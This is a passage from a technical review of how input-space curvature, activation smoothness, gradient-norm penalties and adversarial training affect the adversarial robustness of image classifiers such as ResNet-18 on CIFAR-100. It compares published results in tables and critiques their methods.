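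### The penalty and how it departs from the bound

Training adds this penalty to the loss:

λ_β · Σ β_i + λ_γ · Σ log γ_j

The first sum runs over the activation layers and the second over the batch normalization layers. Srinivas and colleagues set λ_β to 0.0001 and λ_γ to 0.00001. The convolutional and fully connected layers contribute nothing, because their norms are already 1.

The theoretical bound multiplies each layer's curvature by the layer's width and by the slopes of all the layers before it. The penalty drops the widths, replaces the product of the caps with a sum of logarithms, and separates the caps from the β values, because a penalty that grew exponentially with depth would overwhelm the rest of the loss. For example, 17 batch normalization layers in a row with γ = 2 have a product of 131,072, but their logarithms add up to only 11.8.

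However, the penalty no longer limits the curvature of the whole network. Suppose a chain has two softplus layers, each preceded by a linear map of slope 2. If the first has β = 1 and the second β = 10, the bound on normalized curvature is 1 × 2 + 10 × 4 = 42. Swapping the two gives 10 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 24. The penalty is the same in both cases, but the bound is higher when the layer with the larger β comes second, because its β is multiplied by the slopes of both linear maps.

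Srinivas and colleagues also state that γ is at least 1 by construction, so that the penalty can be zero only for a linear network. Their printed code does not enforce this bound, because it stores log γ as an unconstrained number. This keeps γ positive but lets it fall below 1, making log γ negative.

### What the measurements show

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with several methods and averaged measures of the loss's geometry over the test images. The table includes a gradient-norm penalty, which Drucker and Le Cun proposed in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data.

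| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (softplus, β = 1000) | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% |
| LCNN | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% |
| LCNN and gradient-norm penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% |
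| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% |

LCNN cut normalized curvature to about a quarter of the standard value without reducing the gradient norm, so it changed the shape of the loss and not just its scale. Adding the gradient-norm penalty reduced curvature to less than a tenth of the standard value.

Some of these comparisons are less reliable than they look. Each figure is an average of two runs, and the standard network's curvature had a spread of 75. The adversarial training was mild, with three PGD steps and an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, a fifth of the usual test radius. The accuracies are nearly equal partly because the researchers set the penalties by searching for the largest values of λ that did not reduce accuracy.

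### Why a penalty on the gradient lowers curvature

Normalized curvature ignores the scale of the loss, so Srinivas and colleagues did not expect a gradient-norm penalty to reduce it. They explain why it did by splitting the loss Hessian into two parts. One part comes from softmax and the logarithm. Halving the logits' slopes quarters this part but only halves the gradient, so the ratio of the two falls. The other part comes from the bending of the logits, which LCNN targets, so they consider the two penalties complementary.

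The table suggests that the effects of the two penalties overlap. If each penalty removed only its own part of the curvature, the standard network's Hessian norm could be at most about 1,144 + 777 = 1,921, because the norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the norms. The measured norm was 6,062. LCNN's gradients were slightly longer than the standard network's, so LCNN probably did not make the logits much less steep. If so, most of the original curvature must have come from bending logits, and the gradient penalty must have reduced that bending too.

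Singla and Feizi's formula for the Hessian of a logit suggests why a gradient penalty can lower curvature. Each hidden layer contributes a term in which the derivatives of its units' inputs with respect to the image appear twice. So if the penalty makes the early layers less steep, the curvature that later activations cause falls with the square of that steepness.

### Which parts are needed?

To find out which of the three changes mattered, Srinivas and colleagues trained networks with only one of them.

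| Change | Normalized curvature | Hessian norm | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 271 | 6,062 | 77.4% |
| Spectral normalization of convolutions | 359 | 8,381 | 77.6% |
| Capped batch normalization | 66 | 1,087 | 77.3% |
| Centered softplus | 57 | 734 | 77.3% |
| All three (LCNN) | 69 | 1,144 | 77.3% |

Spectral normalization failed on its own because batch normalization cancels its effect. If a convolution's weights all shrink by half, its outputs and their standard deviations also shrink by half, and batch normalization restores the original result by dividing the outputs by their standard deviations. The network can therefore still represent the same functions after its weights are normalized. The rise from 271 to 359 is probably noise, given the spread between runs of the standard network.

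Capping batch normalization and lowering β have similar effects, which may be why either was enough. Dividing a softplus's input by 10 is equivalent to dividing both β and the output by 10. A capped layer sends smaller numbers into the activation, so even a near-ReLU with β = 1000 behaves like a smoother one. The average gradient in this network was still 20.9 long, so another part of the network must have made up for the lost steepness. If that was the last linear layer, which comes after all the activations, it would have increased the logits' gradients and Hessians by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged.

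Larger convolution weights could in principle offset the cap's effect, since they increase the standard deviations and so shrink the multipliers. Weight decay discourages this, and spectral normalization prevents it. Srinivas and colleagues say that limiting only some layers may fail in other architectures because the remaining layers can compensate, but they did not test this. They also did not test centered softplus and capped batch normalization together without spectral normalization, which requires the most computation of the three.

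An even simpler recipe did as well as LCNN. Dombrowski and colleagues had proposed in 2020 to train with plain softplus and weight decay. For a fully connected softplus network g with L weight matrices W₁, …, W_L, they proved that

‖∇²g‖_F ≤ (β/4) · Σ_m ( ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖W_m‖² · ‖W_{m+1}‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ )

where all the norms are Frobenius norms and m runs from 1 to L. Halving β halves the bound. Halving all the weights in a four-layer network divides the terms by between 32 and 256. Weight decay acts directly on these norms, because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Dombrowski and colleagues extended the result to ReLU by treating its second derivative as an infinitely narrow spike at the kink, so weight decay has a provable benefit there too.

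Their experiments used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Weight decay between 0.00005 and 0.005 made saliency maps more stable under noise at comparable accuracy, while values above 0.01 reduced accuracy sharply. Softplus with β = 5 or 10 also reduced accuracy only slightly, and smaller values reduced it a little more. Lowering β reduced the Hessian norm but left the weight norms about the same, so softplus and weight decay work in different ways. Combining both with a penalty on the Hessian produced the most stable maps.

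In the CIFAR-100 comparison, this recipe reached a normalized curvature of 70.4 with 77.4% accuracy, compared with 69.5 and 77.3% for LCNN. Srinivas and colleagues report using a weight decay of 0.0005 for all their networks, including the standard one, so most of the drop from 271 must come from replacing the near-ReLU with a smoother activation. On this network and dataset, the learned caps and spectral normalization did not lower average curvature much further. They may still matter for the worst case over all inputs, which an average over test images cannot measure.

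### Other datasets and networks

Srinivas and colleagues repeated the main comparison on the house-number dataset SVHN and with VGG-11, an older convolutional network without shortcut connections. The table gives normalized curvature.

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, SVHN | VGG-11, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 86 | 78 | 54 |
| LCNN | 70 | 41 | 25 | 30 |
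| Gradient-norm penalty | 89 | 48 | 40 | 33 |
| LCNN and gradient-norm penalty | 25 | 24 | 15 | 17 |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 27 | 24 | 24 |

The combination had the lowest curvature in all four cases, and its accuracy was at most about 0.3 points below the standard network's. The size of the benefit varied a lot, with LCNN alone dividing curvature by 3.9 in the original setting but by only 1.8 for VGG-11 on SVHN, where the standard network was much less curved to begin with. Even mild adversarial training produced lower curvature than LCNN alone in every case, though it lowered VGG-11's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.2 points.

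### Later designs

Later work has developed the parts of this design separately. For example, Entesari and colleagues use 1-Lipschitz layers, which make a plain sum over layers a true bound.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) argues that constraining every layer restricts a network more than robustness requires and reduces the range of functions it can represent. Its method leaves the layers unconstrained and penalizes how strongly the whole network responds along a few input directions, which it recalculates from the weights at each forward pass. For small attack radii, this method matched adversarial training with several PGD steps.

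Most other successors change only the activation. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) smoothed ReLU by averaging it over a bell curve, then trained otherwise identical networks with different amounts of smoothing. They measured the graininess of each gradient map by its average spatial frequency. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette picture, with ten runs each, sharper activations gave grainier maps on average. Graininess is measured within one picture's map, but smoothing the activation also makes the map more stable between pictures.

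Smoothing works much better during training than afterwards. Mehrpanah and colleagues' 2026 comparison on Imagenette measured how far an attack could change the direction of the gradient map, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal). Their transformer used ReLU activations instead of the usual GELU, except when they tested smoothing.

| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
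|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

For the ResNet, smooth activations reduced sensitivity by a factor of six and lowered accuracy by two points. The transformer had much less sensitivity to reduce, even with ReLU. A larger learning rate reduced sensitivity just as much without changing the activation.

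After smoothing, the trained ResNet did no better than guessing among ten classes, so its perfect stability is worthless. The same problem can affect β-smoothing, which computes the saliency map from a smoothed copy of the network. If the copy can no longer classify pictures, its map is weak evidence of why the original network chose a label.

A trained network can tolerate a smaller change, as Hu, Gamba and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, found. They replace every ReLU with

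½ · t · σ(bt/(1 − b)) + ½ · (1 − b) · log(1 + exp(t/(1 − b)))

and leave the weights alone. The number b lies between 0 and 1 (the paper calls it β), and b = 1 gives ReLU. The second half is softplus with a sharpness of 1/(1 − b), and the first is SiLU, another smooth relative of ReLU. Softplus lies above ReLU and SiLU lies below it, so in a deep network either one alone would gradually shift the outputs. Mixing them is an alternative to centering. At t = 0.1 with b = 0.9, softplus gives 0.131 and SiLU 0.071, and their average of 0.101 is almost exactly ReLU's value.

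The best values of b were close to 1. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, b = 0.93 raised robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 0.3% to 9.3%. The same architecture gained 2 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and gains under ℓ2 attacks were smaller still. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the b that scored best on each benchmark.

They also trained a version in which each unit learns its own b and its own mix of the two halves, while the original weights stay frozen. This version raised ResNet-50's average accuracy across 12 new classification tasks from 76.2% to 81.3%. Unlike LCNN, it was trained without a penalty on sharpness. On most tasks the learned values of b clustered near 0 and 1, so the networks combined very smooth units with near-ReLUs instead of giving every unit the same moderate curvature.

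## How curved should an activation function be?

Two groups each adversarially trained the same network many times, changing only the activation, and seem to have reached opposite conclusions. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, recommend activations that bend gently. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, by Yunrui Yu, Hang Su and Jun Zhu, the most robust networks used activations that bend roughly ten times as sharply. Adversarial training lowers a network's input curvature whatever its activation, so a smoother activation might add little.

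### From the activation to the input Hessian

In a network with one hidden layer, the link between the activation's curvature and the network's is exact. Let s be the activation, w_j the weights into hidden unit j, and c_j the weight from that unit to the output:

f(x) = Σ_j c_j · s(w_j·x)

Here Singla and Feizi's formula for the input Hessian reduces to

∇²f(x) = Σ_j c_j · s″(w_j·x) · w_j w_jᵀ

If the weights stay fixed, doubling s″ everywhere doubles the Hessian. Singla and colleagues combine this formula with the bounds of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in which a larger top eigenvalue shortens the fooling distance. They offer the intuition, without proof, that sharply curved activations should make a network easier to fool. They did find larger top eigenvalues with more sharply curved activations in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks.

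Most of this research summarizes an activation's curvature by its peak, the largest absolute value of s″. The peak is β/4 for softplus, whether or not it is centered. It is 0.80 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU, which is t·σ(t), where σ is the slope of softplus with β = 1. ReLU's peak is infinite.

### Smooth adversarial training

The first large experiment favoured smooth activation functions. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against a one-step attack of 4/255 per pixel value and tested it with 200 steps of PGD. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%. Making the ReLU network three times deeper raised robust accuracy only to 39.4%.

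Xie and colleagues suspected that the jump in ReLU's slope led to poor derivatives during training. To test this, they kept ReLU in the network but computed derivatives using the slope of softplus with β = 10. Doing this only for the attack added 1.5 points of robust accuracy, doing it only for the weight updates added 2.8, and doing both added 3.9. Using softplus throughout added 5.7. The network still used ReLU in the first three cases, so about two thirds of softplus's benefit came from better derivatives during training.

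They also checked that the kink itself was the cause. An activation that is zero for negative inputs, like ReLU, but bends smoothly upwards from there reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They then added a kink to a smooth activation, ELU, which equals t for positive inputs and α(exp(t) − 1) for negative ones, so it is smooth only if α = 1. Raising α to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points, but a version of ELU that stays smooth at α = 2 lost only 0.5 points.

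On CIFAR-10, the pattern was less clear. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU, even on the training pictures. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, found that SiLU beat ReLU by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.1 with extra unlabelled pictures. The ranking of the other activations changed when they added those pictures, and they concluded that ReLU remained a good choice.

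### Robust overfitting

Singla and colleagues were trying to solve a different problem, robust overfitting, in which long adversarial training harms robustness on new pictures while still improving it on the training pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described and named this problem in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting develops gradually and also occurs when training uses many attack steps. Rice and colleagues remedied it by stopping training early, and none of the other methods they tried, including stronger weight penalties and most data augmentation, did better.

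Singla and colleagues tested whether the activation function affects this overfitting. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack. LiSHT, t·tanh(t), looks like a rounded absolute value, and Mish is closely related to SiLU.

| Activation | Peak | Training pictures | Test pictures | Gap | Test, stopped early |
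|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 45.1 | 50.3% |
| ReLU | infinite | 82.5% | 49.3% | 33.2 | 51.1% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 16.1 | 50.2% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.0% | 49.2% | 7.8 | 49.6% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 7.2 | 49.4% |

The gap shrank because robustness on the training pictures fell by 36 points, while final robustness on the test pictures stayed between 47% and 49%. A gentle activation therefore made the network fit its training data less closely, but did not make it more robust on new pictures. With early stopping, ReLU was the best of the five.

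The benefit was clearer on CIFAR-100, where final robust test accuracy was 24.3% with SiLU and 18.8% with ReLU. Early stopping removed that difference too, giving 25.8% with SiLU and 25.9% with ReLU. SiLU can thus replace early stopping, which is useful because clean accuracy often keeps improving late in training.

The peak does not fully explain the gaps, since ReLU has a higher peak than LiSHT but a smaller gap. Singla and colleagues also tested leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope k for negative ones. Its peak is infinite for every k except 1, yet raising k from 0 to 0.5 cut the gap from 33 points to 4. They therefore used the size of the jump in slope, |1 − k|, in place of the peak. The slope jumps by 1 for ReLU and by 0.5 for leaky ReLU with k = 0.5, while LiSHT's slope changes by about 2 in total. The important quantity seems to be how much the slope varies over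 the inputs a unit receives, which depends on the size and width of the bend as well as its peak.

### A best range of 4 to 10

Yu, Su and Zhu varied the peak over a much wider range. They started from softplus and generated two more activations by repeatedly differentiating and multiplying by t. The first step gives t·σ(βt), which is called Swish, or SiLU when β = 1. The peaks of the three forms are β/4, β/2 and β, so β can be chosen to give each form any peak.

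They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with β from 1 to 50, using DAJAT, a form of adversarial training that relies on data augmentation. All tests used AutoAttack at 8/255. At the same β, the three shapes gave quite different robust accuracies. When robust accuracy was plotted against the peak instead of β, the three curves nearly coincided up to a peak of about 15, and all were highest between 4 and 10. This range was also best with two other training methods (TRADES and DKL), with a wider network, and on CIFAR-100.

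| Activation | Peak | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| Softplus, β = 28 | 7 | 86.7% | 54.6% |
| Swish, β = 14 | 7 | 87.2% | 54.8% |
| Third form, β = 7 | 7 | 86.1% | 54.5% |

An earlier paper from the same group, *RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar optimum. It presents its activation as new, but the formula simplifies to softplus with limits on the size of the input. The activation worked best at β = 36, where its second derivative peaks at 9, and reached 52.0% robust accuracy against 49.8% for ReLU. The paper attributes the gain to lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random labels. The limits on the input may also have contributed, because at β = 36 they cut off every input larger than about 1.85.

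In 2026, Yu, Su and Zhu explained the optimum by curvature in the weights, not in the input. For the two-layer network above with the loss ½(f − y)², the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight from pixel i to unit j is

(c_j · s′ · x_i)² + (f − y) · c_j · s″ · x_i²

The activation's second derivative, s″, appears here too, but it is multiplied by the prediction error and the squared pixel value instead of by the weights, as it is in the input Hessian. Yu, Su and Zhu computed the root mean square of these second derivatives over all the weights of a network. It was lowest when the peak of s″ was between 4 and 10, and higher for smaller or larger peaks, so they argue that activations in this range lead training to flatter minima, which generalize better.

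The evidence for this explanation is weak. The measurements come from networks trained without adversarial examples, so nobody knows whether the adversarially trained networks show the same pattern. The formula could explain why a high peak might sharpen the loss, but not why a low peak would. The scaling experiments of Walter and colleagues also showed that flatness in the weights can change without making a network easier or harder to fool. Yu, Su and Zhu do not report the input Hessian, but their most robust networks would have had *higher* input curvature than their SiLU networks if the trend that Singla and colleagues measured holds there too.

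Other recent work is less relevant to curvature. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, compared eleven activation functions under adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that ReLU usually did best. But they measured robustness with FGSM, a single-step attack that can badly overestimate it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports gains from rescaling the activations inside a network, but does not vary the curvature of the activation function.

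### Rescaling the weights changes the peak

Yu, Su and Zhu trained each setting only once, because adversarial training takes so much computation. One run is probably enough to establish an advantage over ReLU, since the advantage is more than 3 points and Gowal and colleagues found that repeated runs of ordinary adversarial training varied by about 0.2. The three shapes also provide a rough replication, because their scores at a peak of 7 are within 0.3 points of one another. Single runs are weaker evidence for the exact limits of 4 and 10.

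A larger doubt is whether the peak is a property of the activation at all. As with softplus earlier, changing the sharpness of any of the three forms is the same as rescaling its input and output. If s_β is the activation with sharpness β, then

s_β(t) = s₁(βt) / β

so

c · s_β(w·x) = (c/β) · s₁(βw·x)

A Swish unit with β = 14 therefore computes exactly the same function as a SiLU unit whose incoming weights are 14 times as large and whose outgoing weights are 14 times as small. One has a peak of 7 and the other a peak of 0.5. (Any constant added before the activation also has to grow by a factor of 14.)

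The same holds for a whole ResNet-18. After standardizing each channel, batch normalization applies a learned scale and shift. If all the scales and shifts in a β = 14 network are multiplied by 14, and the last layer's weights are divided by 14, a SiLU network with the resulting parameters computes the same function. Every β therefore gives the same set of functions, so Yu, Su and Zhu's claim that a peak below 4 limits what a network can express cannot be literally true. The choice of β can only affect which of those functions training finds.

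Training does treat the two versions differently. Batch normalization scales normally start at 1, and weight decay, if it applies to them, pulls them towards zero. A unit's behaviour depends on how wide the bend is compared with the spread of its inputs. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, only about 8% of them fall where the slope of softplus with β = 28 is between 5% and 95% of its maximum, so the unit acts almost like a ReLU. With β = 1, nearly all of them fall in that range. If the inputs were spread ten times as widely, a peak curvature of 0.7 would have the same effect as a peak of 7 does now. The range from 4 to 10 may therefore hold only for networks with batch normalization and the usual starting values and weight decay.

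Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, provide some support for this. They adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks and found that smooth activations worked well only under some training settings. Exempting the scales and shifts of batch normalization from weight decay was crucial. The rescaling argument would explain why. Weight decay shrinks the scales, which confines a smooth unit's inputs to the middle of its bend, where it is nearly linear. ReLU avoids this because shrinking its input only shrinks its output. Huang and colleagues chose ReLU for their final design.

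Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) provide more support in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*. They made β a trainable parameter shared by the whole network. When they trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 plus six million generated pictures, learning β raised Swish's robust accuracy from 55.1% to 60.4%. By the rescaling argument, a learned β adds no new functions to a network with batch normalization, so the gain must have come from how the network trained.

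A direct test would change the starting scales or the weight decay and check whether the best peak moves. Yu, Su and Zhu varied neither on its own. Their two architectures gave results that agree, but this does not answer the question because both use batch normalization.

### How far do the two findings conflict?

The 2021 and 2026 papers mostly measure different things. Singla and colleagues recommend low curvature because it shrinks the gap between training and test robustness, whereas Yu, Su and Zhu look for the highest test robustness. Singla and colleagues also varied β in Swish, and these results fit the later paper well:

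| β | Peak | Training pictures | Test pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% | 20.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% | 33.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% | 38.6 |

The network that was most robust on test pictures had the largest gap. Its peak of 5 is within the range that Yu, Su and Zhu later found. The papers' results differ more on the size of the benefit. With early stopping, Swish with a peak of 5 beat ReLU by 0.3 points in 2021, while Swish with a peak of 7 beat it by 3.4 points in 2026.

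Comparisons between SiLU and ReLU vary even more. SiLU is more robust in some and less robust in others, so an activation's peak curvature doesn't determine robustness by itself.

| Source | Data and network | SiLU's robust accuracy minus ReLU's |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | +9.3 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | +0.8 |
| Singla and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, stopped early | −1.7 |
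| Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | +1.5 |
| Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and generated pictures, WideResNet | −4.2 |
| Yu, Su and Zhu | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, DAJAT | −3.3 |

The amount of training data probably explains part of this. The two rows from Dai and colleagues differ only in their data, and SiLU led without the generated pictures but fell behind with them. Softplus with β = 1, which bends even more gently, gained 4.7 points from the extra pictures, while ReLU gained 13.3. This would make sense if a gentle activation works by limiting how closely a network fits its training data. Such a limit helps when data are scarce and overfitting is the main danger, but it hurts when data are plentiful. When β was learned during training, it moved towards sharper, more ReLU-like shapes. DAJAT's data augmentation may act like extra pictures, which would help explain why SiLU did so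 badly in the 2026 comparison.

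## What do the cheaper methods give up against adversarial training?

A smoother activation adds almost no training time, but the networks in those comparisons still went through adversarial training, which takes several times as long as ordinary training. Low-curvature networks, curvature penalties and gradient-norm penalties are attempts to get similar robustness without generating adversarial examples.

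### Where the time goes

An ordinary training step takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its derivatives. PGD repeats both passes at every attack step, and the steps can't run in parallel because each starts where the last one ended. Training against a three-step attack therefore takes eight passes per batch instead of two.

An attack step takes less compute than an ordinary training step because it doesn't need derivatives with respect to the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the usual ten attack steps make a training step take nine times as much compute. A rough count gives nearly the same figure. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of compute, and the derivatives with respect to the layers' inputs and to the weights take one unit each.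 An ordinary training step then takes 3 units, and ten attack steps take 20. TRADES, the variant they use, trains on both the original and the altered picture, which adds 6. The total is 26 units, or 8.7 times the compute of an ordinary step.

A gradient-norm penalty has no attack loop, but training has to differentiate the gradient itself. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) count five passes per batch with the penalty. On eight GPUs, a batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 with the penalty and 2.94 with three-step adversarial training, roughly in proportion to their 2, 5 and 8 passes.

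Srinivas and colleagues timed their ResNet-18 networks on a single older card:

| Training | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| Standard, or softplus and weight decay | 100 |
| LCNN | 160 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 270 |
| LCNN and gradient-norm penalty | 350 |
| CURE | 500 |
| Adversarial training, three steps | 500 |

Most of LCNN's extra minute comes from spectral normalization, which made no difference to average curvature in the tests. CURE took as long as adversarial training, probably because it differentiates gradients at two points instead of one.

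LCNN with the gradient penalty took 70% as long as adversarial training. The difference in time depends on how many attack steps adversarial training uses. If each pass took the same time, ten-step adversarial training would take about 1,400 seconds per epoch, four times as long as LCNN with the gradient penalty.

### Robustness to small changes

Srinivas and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-100 networks with PGD at four ℓ2 sizes. All the networks had clean accuracy between 76.5% and 77.4%. The table gives robust accuracy, averaged over two runs.

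| Training | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 37.6% | 23.4% | 16.1% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 60.9% | 38.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
| LCNN | 61.2% | 39.7% | 25.6% | 17.7% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 71.9% | 61.1% | 49.2% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 71.4% | 61.3% | 49.6% | 39.0% |
| LCNN and gradient-norm penalty | 72.7% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 72.8% | 64.7% | 54.8% | 45.0% |

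Lowering curvature alone barely helped. LCNN had about a quarter of the standard network's normalized curvature but gained only 2.2 points at size 0.1 and 1.6 at size 0.2. Softplus with weight decay lowered curvature just as much and gained even less. The gradient penalty gained more than 20 points at both sizes.

The gradient penalty also lowers curvature, so either shorter gradients or lower curvature could explain why its network is more robust than the standard one. A comparison with LCNN helps separate these causes, because the two networks had similar normalized curvature (89 with the penalty and 70 with LCNN). The average gradient norm was 8.9 with the penalty and 22.0 with LCNN, so shorter gradients probably account for most of the difference in robustness between them.

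The CURE results support this. CURE's gradients were as long as those of the gradient-penalty network and its normalized curvature was 30% higher, yet the two networks' robust accuracies were within a percentage point of each other at every size. So most of CURE's benefit in this test seems to have come from making the loss less steep.

Low curvature helped once the gradients were short. Adding LCNN to the gradient penalty raised robust accuracy by 0.8, 2.3, 3.8 and 4.6 points at the four attack sizes, although it made the gradients slightly longer. The quadratic analysis predicts that the benefit grows with attack size.

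But cutting curvature to 25 should have changed the results far more than it did, because all four attacks went beyond the crossover distance of about 0.02 for a curvature of 89. Much of the measured bending probably happens over distances too short to matter to an attacker, as in the earlier example of a rippled function.

Adversarial training was the most robust method at every size, although its normalized curvature was more than twice that of the combination (64 against 25). Its gradients were slightly smaller, and it directly lowers the loss at the points an attack reaches.

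### How hard was the test?

The attacks were small. Even the largest was less than half the usual ℓ2 size of 0.5.

Testing only with small attacks can make a low-compute method look better than it is. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compared four one-step adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, networks trained with plain FGSM kept 74.7% accuracy at 2/255 and 61.6% at 4/255, the latter within half a point of the best method. At 8/255, they kept 0%, while the best method kept 42.4% and had a clean accuracy of 79.8%.

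The adversarial training that Srinivas and colleagues used for comparison was also mild. It used attacks of size 0.1, and the two largest test attacks were bigger than that. It lowered clean accuracy by only half a point, which left room for stronger training. The researchers tuned the penalties but report only one setting for adversarial training.

The smaller differences are uncertain because there were only two runs. The combination's clean accuracy was 0.3 points higher than adversarial training's, but that is about as large as the spread between runs. At attack size 0.2 it was 2.3 points lower, a more convincing difference because the spreads there were 0.8 and 0.6.

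An appendix adds two attacks from AutoAttack: APGD-t, a self-adjusting PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, and the gradient-free Square Attack.

| Training | Clean | APGD-t | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7% | 22.1% | 52.9% |
| LCNN | 76.6% | 23.7% | 52.2% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.4% | 50.3% | 64.7% |
| LCNN and gradient-norm penalty | 76.6% | 52.5% | 64.7% |
| CURE | 75.9% | 50.1% | 63.5% |
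| Adversarial training | 75.5% | 55.2% | 66.9% |
| CURE and gradient-norm penalty | 74.2% | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| LCNN, gradient-norm penalty and adversarial training | 75.4% | 59.2% | 66.9% |

The appendix doesn't give the attack size, but the APGD-t figures are close to the earlier PGD figures for 0.15. The percentages differ by multiples of about 0.1 points, which suggests a test on about 1,000 pictures. A figure near 50% would then have a standard error of 1.6 points, so the small differences in this table are weak evidence by themselves. But the single methods rank in much the same order as before. Square was less successful than APGD-t against every network, so there is no sign that the penalties merely produced misleading gradients.

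The last two rows show that adversarial training alone was not the best compromise between clean accuracy and robustness. Adding LCNN and the gradient penalty to it raised accuracy under APGD-t by 4 points and barely changed clean accuracy. CURE with the gradient penalty was even more accurate under APGD-t, without training on adversarial examples, but its clean accuracy was another 1.3 points lower. CURE alone also takes as long as three-step adversarial training.

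### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested a gradient-norm penalty at a standard attack size and on a much larger scale. They trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, to minimize

λ_CE · L + λ_GN · (ε/σ) · ‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient. They set ε to 4/255, the usual attack size for ImageNet. The network receives pixel values divided by σ = 0.225, so ε/σ is the attack size in the network's own units.

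This sum is the right measure for an ℓ∞ attack, because a linear loss can rise by at most ε times the sum. If the loss were exactly linear and both weights λ were 1, the formula would equal the loss after an FGSM step. The penalty therefore approximates adversarial training, but becomes less accurate as curvature increases. The researchers used weights of 0.8 for the loss and 1.2 for the penalty.

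They started from a network that had already been through ordinary training and continued for 100 epochs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training, three steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

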